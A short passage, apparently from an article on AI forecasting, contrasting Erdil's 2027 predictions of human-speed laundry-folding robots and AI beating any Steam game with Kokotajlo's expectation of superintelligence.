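Their predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.
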